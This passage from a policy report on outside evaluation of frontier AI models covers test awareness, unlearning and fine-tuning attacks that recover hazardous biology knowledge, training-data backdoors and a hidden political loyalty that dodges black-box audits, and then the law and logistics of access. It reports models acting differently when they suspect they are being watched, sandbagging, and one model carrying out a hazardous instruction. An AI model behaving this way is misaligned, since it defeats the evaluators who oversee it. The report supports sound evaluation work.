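None of these counts establishes that unspoken awareness changed what the model did. To investigate that, Anthropic weakened three patterns in the activations of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which were linked to recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently under observation. It also weakened several unrelated patterns to check whether any interference would cause bad behaviour. Weakening the test-related patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly the model's willingness to help people misuse it. Deception, Apollo's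 main concern, changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

Evidence from other models is also mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of those where its reasoning showed no suspicion. This comparison is weaker evidence than the o3 experiment, because the episodes that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* did not find that awareness systematically influenced outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

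*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the tests measured. In the system card for Mythos 5, a newer model, Anthropic reported that rates of test awareness were still significant and that the model did not always express this awareness.

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs cannot tell which results to trust, because the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume this awareness is always present and always affects results, which goes further than the evidence supports. If the model writes down its suspicions, the evaluator needs to be able to read and edit that reasoning. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to read the model's activations, and to change them to establish whether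 test awareness caused the behavior.

### Did the developer really remove hazardous knowledge?

Developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Asking the model questions is a poor way to check whether this worked, because the model may retain knowledge that ordinary prompts don't elicit.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

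| Version of the model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A black-box tester would have found Representation Rerouting almost perfect, since the best prompt attack barely beat guessing, but changing the model brought back most of the knowledge the method was meant to remove. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

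Biology knowledge that returns within 16 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers was probably in the model all along. A developer could object that the fine-tuning taught the model the material again. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of a similar size from scratch after filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, and these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. The experiments differed in other ways, so the step counts are not directly comparable.

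O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Showing that a model lacks hazardous knowledge therefore does not establish that it cannot help with a hazardous task. An evaluator can test whether it can help by giving it relevant documents, which requires only query access.

The Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model scored 81% on the company's own test, against 90.5% for a version without the cut, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026). Those scores describe the model as Moonshot trained it, so an evaluator would want to know how much further training it takes to close the gap.

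Fine-tuning a model is a useful test even if the public will never have its weights. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks usually recovered more suppressed capability than the best prompt attacks, so fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what a better future prompt might recover.

### Did someone tamper with the training data?

An attacker can plant documents in a model's training data to give it a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion, and for the largest model they made up 0.00016% of the training text. Ordinary tests can easily miss such a backdoor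 because the model behaves normally unless someone happens to use the phrase.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a subtler kind of tampering in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained versions of an open model, Qwen 2.5, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of conversations with such users and almost never in others.

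Five black-box techniques failed to expose the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what kind of conversation would activate it. Auditors who knew which politician the model favoured, but not what would activate the loyalty, did slightly better, and their most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model. But an AI system that read samples of the training data could pick out planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it became less accurate as they became rarer.

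Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that the dataset can be a better place to look for backdoors than the model. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, expected backdoors to remain very hard to find with black-box access to the model, even for an evaluator who had the full dataset. But Lamerton and Roger sampled only 100 conversations from each dataset, and a sample of that size would almost certainly miss 250 documents among many millions. The detailed breakdown of data that AL3 offers would not reveal them either. To find them, the evaluator needs to search the whole dataset, but does not need to take a copy.

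Access to a model's activations may sometimes substitute for access to its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their verbalizer, which describes activations in words, to an automated auditor investigating a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The auditor could find the root cause of the misbehavior without seeing the training data.

### Equal access for outside and in-house evaluators

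Apollo and AVERI propose that outside evaluators testing for deception and loss of control should get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on. The developer could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well. The rule would cover tools like the one Anthropic used to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested.

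Giving outside testers the same access the developer's own staff used fits well with asking for the least access a test needs. If a developer argues that its model is safe because it behaved well with test awareness suppressed, an outsider cannot properly challenge that claim without suppressing test awareness too. This rule also makes the developer justify a refusal, which is sensible because the developer knows what access its staff used.

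But a rule based on the developer's own practice gives outsiders little access when that practice is poor. A developer that never examined its model's activations would not have to share them, which might discourage it from ever examining them. A government may also want to investigate questions that the developer has neglected, such as whether a foreign state planted documents in the training data. Apollo's proposal would partly solve this problem by setting a fixed minimum of access, which covers raw written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and activations. Apollo has an interest in wider access because it tests models for the leading developers, though that does not make its argument wrong.

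### The case against asking for everything

Many tests of dangerous ability need only the model's outputs. If a helpful-only model breaks into a practice computer network, testers can conclude that it has that ability without reading its activations. Access to the activations would expose more of the developer's secrets, and asking for it would give the developer another reason to refuse.

Deeper access also takes time and staff on both sides. The developer must set up protections and assign people to supervise, and Charnock and colleagues note that the developer may have few employees with the right experience. A long evaluation can delay a release, or the developer may keep changing the model until the tested version no longer matches the one it sells. The evaluator needs time to use what it receives. The testers in the sandbagging contest spent 240 hours on five models and still misjudged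 three. An agency with one week might learn more from word probabilities than from activations it has no time to analyse.

Methods for reading a model's internals also produce errors. In the sandbagging contest, probes for deception correctly flagged one dishonest model but also raised false alarms over honest models' odd habits. Verbalizers produce false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, one might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify readings of test awareness, because nobody can directly observe what a model believes.

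These tools are most useful when an evaluator can confirm what they suggest by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

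When a model behaves in visibly odd ways, like the one that answered in Russian, an evaluator could save effort by starting with outputs and requesting more access only after something looks wrong. To test for a well-hidden capability or a secret loyalty, the evaluator has to get fine-tuning or data access before testing begins, because early tests of the outputs would turn up nothing suspicious.

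## Setting the legal duty to share and the duty to keep secret

Once an evaluator has decided what access it needs, it can get that access through a law that requires developers to share or through an agreement negotiated with the developer. Either way, the developer will want the government to accept a duty to keep the material secret and use it only for the agreed tests. One bill before the US Senate would require developers to share without imposing that duty on the government.

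### Compulsory and voluntary access

The main weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can refuse it when it matters most. Five AI companies have agreed to let the US government test their models. But The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that a company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can still legally release the model without submitting it for testing. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups wrote to US Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory and independent audits. ARI (2026), one of the groups, published the letter.

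Compulsion also has drawbacks. A developer that resents an order may supply only what the order requires, and outsiders often do not know what to request. Under voluntary arrangements, developers have told government testers about known weaknesses in their filters, which a general demand for "information" might never have produced. A company can also challenge an order in court, and the case could easily last longer than the evaluation.

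A statute can require developers to take part in testing, while an agreement settles how each test will run.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is the clearest American example of a duty to share. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the bill in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which also runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

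The bill would cover any AI system whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

Developers would have to participate and, on request, provide the material the programme needs. The bill lists five kinds:

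- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- its "interface engine or other implementation"
- detailed information about its training and architecture

The bill does not define "interface engine", which may be a slip for "inference engine", another name for inference code.

A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum. A year of violation would cost at least $365 million, which a leading developer might be able to afford. The ban depends on whether the developer cooperates, so a developer that took part and handed over what the department requested could still release a model that performed alarmingly in every test.

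"Deploy" means giving anyone outside the developer access, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without breaching the ban. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but criticises it for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. However, the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start training an advanced system as a developer, so the Secretary could arguably request material before release. Even then, the developer would not have to volunteer anything, and a partly trained model might not yet have crossed the threshold.

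The programme would offer "standardized and classified testing", using attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world. Where feasible, it would also arrange blind evaluations and classified assessments by third parties. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

Classification would restrict the work to people with security clearances and make leaks a serious offence. But it would protect national security secrets rather than the developer's commercial interests as such. A cleared official elsewhere in government might still learn a developer's methods if their job required it.

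### What the bill leaves out

S. 2938 has no clause on trade secrets. It does not regulate where the department stores the materials, whether other agencies may have them, or what officials may do with them after a test. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill does not require anyone to return or destroy the materials.

The department could request only what was "necessary to carry out the program", but this limit is weak because the programme's tasks are broad. They include drawing up options for government oversight of superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". A developer might therefore have to give its weights to the officials planning how the government could take control of the technology.

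The bill would leave the department free to test a model in a sandbox and leave the weights with the developer, but would not require it to do so. The department would have only 90 days from enactment to set up the programme, and taking a copy of the weights might be the quickest way to start.

The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee after its introduction, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial tracker, shows no later step. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican member of the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but industry opposition could still stop it.

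In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill was still not law in early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The EU AI Act

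The EU's AI Act imposes both a duty to share and a duty of confidentiality. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, and Article 78 limits what it may do with the information it gets.

| | S. 2938 (proposed) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
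| What officials can request | Code, training data, weights, implementation and technical details | Access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code |
| Limits on requests | Material must be necessary for the programme | Data must be strictly necessary, and each access request must give its purpose, reasons and deadline |
| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day and a ban on deployment | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
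| Trade secrets | No clause | Officials and others applying the Act must protect them |
| Storage | No clause | Officials must protect the data and delete it when they no longer need it |
| Sharing with foreign regulators | No clause | Allowed where necessary, under confidentiality arrangements |

The Commission can request access to a model under Article 92 for two reasons only. It can check whether the developer complies with the Act, if documents were not enough to establish this. It can also investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Before requesting access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards.

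Article 92 mentions source code but not weights or training data. The phrase "other appropriate technical means" could plausibly cover tests that run on the weights, but it is less clear that the Commission could demand a copy. Developers have a good argument against copying because officials may request only strictly necessary data, and a copy is hard to justify if the Commission could answer its question using a sandbox.

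Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside experts whom the Commission appoints. The duty has exceptions, including for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, and authorities can still issue warnings. Article 78 restricts secondary use less directly than the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms and expressly limits the use of information that officials collect under it to the purposes of that law. A developer might worry that what the Commission learns in a safety test could prompt an investigation of something else.

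The AI Act also does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. The Commission's power is therefore least certain before release, when an evaluation could prevent the most harm.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap. Developers that sign it agree to give their model evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, written reasoning and a version of the model with few safeguards. They also agree to consider the security risks of that access and protect against them. These terms apply to a developer's own evaluators and to outsiders it admits, so they do not give the Commission a right of access. Signing is voluntary, although developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

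Developers that sign the code promise not to sue independent researchers who test models after release, provided the researchers follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. A developer can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing them would materially increase a systemic risk.

### CAISI's agreements

US government testing began with two memoranda of understanding that CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. The announcement describes joint research and feedback to the companies but gives no terms for intellectual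 property, storage or deletion.

When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced safeguards. The Next Web reports that the agreements are not contracts and that companies can leave at any time.

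The freedom to leave lets a developer stop sending new models, but it does not protect what officials have already learned. If the agreements are not contracts, the developer may also be unable to sue for breach when an official ignores the terms. A binding agreement would make both the evaluator's access and the developer's secrecy more reliable.

### The June 2026 executive order and its secret framework

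The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) comes closer to specifying protections. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the order, the government's access would come with requirements on secrecy, cybersecurity, insider leaks, intellectual property, and how officials may use or disclose what they receive. S. 2938 and CAISI's published terms contain no restriction on use.

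The order does not explain what these requirements are. It covers access to models and does not mention training data or code. It also disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that wanted an enforceable promise would need a separate agreement.

The details may be in the framework itself, which the White House finished by its deadline at the start of August. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal records, and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know who was participating, under what legal authority and on what terms (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber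 Director Complaint*, 2026).

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index the government supplied instead. The index lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Seven pages leave little room for detailed rules on custody or liability, so any such rules are probably in separate agreements with the companies.

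Another 28 records identify "trusted partners", organisations that may use a model before its general release. The government withheld these records partly because the names came from developers' confidential customer lists. This is some evidence that officials protect commercial secrets when outsiders request them, but it does not show what limits apply inside the government.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unclear whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with other governments. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 made this question urgent for the UK institute. Conner also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A developer that believes officials can obstruct its model's release may not feel free to reject their access terms, even under an order that disclaims licensing.

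### The frontier AI bills of late 2026

Three other proposals in Congress would make access depend less on developers' goodwill. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up government evaluations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would give developers a strong reason to provide whatever evaluators requested. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators could then study a model closely without taking a copy, but they would still need rules on what they could record and report.

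Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026.

### What US law already protects

S. 2938 does not mention trade secrets, but general laws would still give developers some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders must lose their jobs and can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year.

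The Act protects an AI developer's secrets only in part. Congress, or an agency acting under valid regulations, can authorise a disclosure. The Act mainly covers federal employees, so it may not apply to the outside assessors that S. 2938 proposes. It punishes disclosure but does not restrict how an agency uses the information. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

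FOIA's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Model weights would probably qualify either way, but an explicit assurance would strengthen the case for withholding them.

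Congress can provide firmer protection by forbidding disclosure in another statute. FOIA's Exemption 3 incorporates some nondisclosure rules from other federal laws, as the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) explains. The government used this exemption to withhold the AI framework, relying on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. S. 2938 contains no nondisclosure rule for Exemption 3 to incorporate. Neither exemption lets an agency withhold information from Congress, which would receive the programme's findings every year.

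An existing kind of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), offers developers much of what they want. Federal laboratories can sign one with a company, and the law forbids them to disclose trade secrets they obtain from the company under it. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary information. If the government disclosed a developer's secrets, a developer with a CRADA would have a much clearer claim than a developer relying on a memorandum that either side could abandon.

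### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Developers can also invoke the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether disclosing a trade secret could count as taking property.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety research on its pesticides before it could sell them. The agency could use this research when it considered competitors' products, and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended largely on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the research, which varied by submission date because the law had changed twice.

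| When Monsanto submitted its research | What the pesticide law promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for material that the company marked as a trade secret | Yes, if the agency broke the promise |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with advance notice of how the agency could use and disclose the research | No, if the agency followed the law |

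The Trade Secrets Act was already in force before 1972, but the Court did not treat it as a promise of confidentiality to companies. Even when the government had broken a promise, Monsanto could not stop the agency from acting and could only claim compensation afterwards.

A developer that submitted its weights under S. 2938 would know that the statute did not guarantee secrecy. On a straightforward reading of *Monsanto*, the developer would therefore have little ground for compensation if the government later lawfully disclosed or reused the weights.

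A developer could reasonably reply that selling AI models is an ordinary business and that the government cannot demand trade secrets in exchange for permission to do it. The Court had treated Monsanto's disclosure as given in exchange for a government benefit, permission to sell pesticides. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit of that kind. A federal appeals court had already blocked a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002).

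An explicit promise would reduce this uncertainty. It would also give officials a financial reason to leave the weights with the developer, since breaking the promise could expose the government to a claim for the value of a leading AI model.

xAI has tried a similar argument against California. A state law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would take its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

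This ruling suggests that a developer needs to identify the secret it would lose, which would be easier if an agency demanded the weights and code themselves. But the ruling was preliminary and concerned a public summary, so it does not settle whether a government can demand a complete dataset in private.

### Clauses for an access agreement

General laws leave gaps, so each evaluation needs its own written terms, even where a statute makes participation compulsory. The table lists terms that would protect the developer without letting it control the findings.

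| Clause | A workable term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The evaluator may use the material only to test listed safety claims, and may send results only to named offices |
| Custody | The developer keeps the weights, code and data, and the evaluator gets a right to run agreed tests on them |
| Personnel | Only named and vetted people may take part, and those who read training code may not do similar work for a competitor for a year |
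| Retention | The evaluator keeps its questions, scores and test records, while both sides delete altered models and saved activations by a fixed date |
| Redaction | The developer may remove trade secrets, personal data and hazardous details from a public report, but must mark and justify each cut |
| Publication | The evaluator may publish after 30 business days unless publication would create a serious danger |
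| Liability | The government pays for proven losses up to a fixed sum, and the developer agrees not to sue testers who follow the rules |
| Disputes | A neutral expert settles disagreements about tests within two working days, and a court hears claims for damages |

The purpose clause is the developer's main protection against the government's other interests. It should rule out using the results in purchasing decisions or intelligence operations. Naming the recipients matters because officials can share results informally. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The clause needs an exception for urgent danger, so that testers who discover that a model can shut down a hospital network can warn the hospital.

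Leaving custody with the developer has legal as well as technical advantages. FOIA generally covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls, so files that never leave the developer are less likely to be open to requests. Federal law also restricts the destruction of government records, which may make it harder for an agency that takes a copy of the weights to promise to delete them.

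Rules on personnel have to balance secrecy against recruitment. People who can evaluate leading models can usually also work for the companies that make them, and a long ban on changing jobs would drive them away from government. A ban limited to those who read training code would affect fewer people. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, noting that they have secure facilities and that their contracts already restrict outside work.

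The developer should be able to remove secrets from a report, but not conclusions that embarrass it. If a passage contains both, the evaluator can rewrite it to give the conclusion without the technical detail. An unredacted version should go to a small group of cleared officials, who can check whether the developer is using secrecy to hide a fault. Anthropic has accepted a similar limit, under which it can narrowly redact reports by the outside evaluators it hosts but cannot veto them.

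A federal agency usually cannot promise unlimited compensation, because it may not commit money that Congress has not provided. Any fixed sum it promised in an access agreement would probably be far below the value of a leading model. The developer would have to accept some uninsured risk, buy insurance, or ask Congress to approve a larger guarantee. The agreement should also state who pays if the model escapes during a test and damages someone else's computers, since mistakes on both sides could contribute to that harm.

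Most disputes will arise during testing, for example over whether a new prompt falls within the agreed purpose, and a court would take too long to settle them. Until the neutral expert rules, the agreement can allow a contested test to run inside the sandbox if it poses no danger to anyone outside, but bar a contested result from leaving. This stops the developer from using objections to delay a test until time runs out, and stops the evaluator from releasing a result before the expert has decided whether it is secret.

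## Choosing where the tests run and guarding the site

Even when an access agreement leaves the weights in the developer's custody, the two sides still have to decide whose building and machines to use. The evaluator now usually sends prompts over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, but its staff can also work in the developer's offices. Alternatively, the developer can deliver its weights to a government facility, or both sides can load their material into an enclave (a hardware-protected part of a computer) on a cloud company's machines.

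| | Remote testing through an API | Evaluators at the developer | Weights at a government facility | Enclave on a third party's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could copy the model? | Only the developer's staff, though an evaluator could distil it | Evaluators who get past the developer's controls | Officials, contractors and intruders | Nobody outside the developer, if the enclave works |
| Who could see the tests? | The developer | The developer, unless the evaluator brings protected equipment | Only the government | Only the evaluator, if the enclave works |
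| Who could falsify the results? | The developer, by substituting another model | The developer, though evaluators can check its records | The developer, by delivering another model, or officials, by altering it | The developer, by loading another model |
| Who could halt the work? | The developer | The developer | The government | The cloud company, and either side if both must approve each run |
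| What does it cost? | Computing time | Staff time on both sides and office space | Chips, a secure building and guards | Rented hardware and work to adapt the developer's software |

In all four arrangements the evaluator could also misreport its own results, unless the developer or a neutral expert can check the scores.

### What each site protects

Remote testing suits questions that need only a model's outputs. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, for example, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) used an API to run it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR needed harder tasks, and testing at another site would not have changed that. But METR also relied on a small amount of evidence that Anthropic chose to share, which a remote tester can do little to check.

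Remote testing needs no new building, but computing time can be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined a hacking incident at OpenAI, used about $400,000 in free API credits, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

Evaluators in the developer's offices can follow up a surprising result immediately by opening the relevant records or asking the engineer who trained the model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that on-site testing also allows stronger physical security than remote testing. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and drug factories, and vetted reviewers examined Huawei's telecoms code for the British government in a centre the company owned.

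The main drawback for the developer is that a visitor who came to study one system may learn about others. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, seating them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out, and restricting which jobs they can accept afterwards. The main drawback for the evaluator is that the evaluator still depends on the developer's machines. A dishonest developer could give visitors a different model, but it would also have to falsify its records and persuade its staff to go along.

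A government facility offers the most protection for the tests but the least for the model. Testing there may be necessary when the test is classified, since the developer's staff may not have clearance to see questions about nuclear weapons. But officials could copy the weights, and the developer could not stop the testing once it had delivered them. The developer could reduce these risks by bringing the weights on its own locked machines and removing the machines after the test.

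Running one copy of a model takes a manageable amount of hardware. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills two terabytes. A server with eight AI chips of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least two such servers. Finishing thousands of long tests in a few weeks would take many more servers, and the government would have to keep buying newer chips as models grew.

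An enclave on a third party's cloud could protect both sets of secrets, if its hardware and software work as designed. The cloud company could not read the material, but it could switch off the machines. Some of the largest cloud companies build AI models or own shares in a developer, so a rival developer might not want to depend on them. An enclave can also run in the developer's building, where visiting evaluators could use it.

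As of late 2026, sending staff to the developer is usually a government evaluator's best choice when a test needs more than a model's outputs. Developers have agreed to it, the weights stay where they are, and evaluators can examine code and data on the same visit. Remote testing is still adequate for many tests of dangerous abilities, and a government facility makes sense for the few tests that the developer must not see.

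### From a three-week pilot to resident evaluators

Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025) called on-site testing preferable but not yet feasible. One year later, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues describe as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that take actions with software tools) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some METR staff received even a redacted version.

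A second visit followed in July and August, after the hacking incident at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they spent six days there in total because OpenAI invited them back twice, once to answer questions raised by their first report and once to supply a fuller set of records. Charnock and colleagues note that the visitors could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

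In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

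On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements across the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and their development | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults |
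| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the developer can remove from a report | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
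| What the evaluator can reveal about limits | That the developer made cuts, and whether findings depended on them | How cuts affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's agreements cover more material than outside evaluators usually see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI lists source code, training data and discussions with its researchers among the resources it would provide, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have done this with a closed model. However, Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

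Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations intend to conduct a deeper assessment in early 2027.

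On-site testing is therefore feasible now, but none of these evaluators is a government body. One draft bill in Congress would place government staff inside companies. Today, a government evaluator would have to negotiate that arrangement and find the staff for it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo is sending six employees to OpenAI for four months. A team of that size would take a fifth of CAISI's staff.

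Money is a smaller problem for some nonprofits than for the US government. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times CAISI's yearly budget. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI will supply computing power, devices and a place to work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. A publicly funded evaluator would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own evaluator.

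### Who can cut or delay the findings

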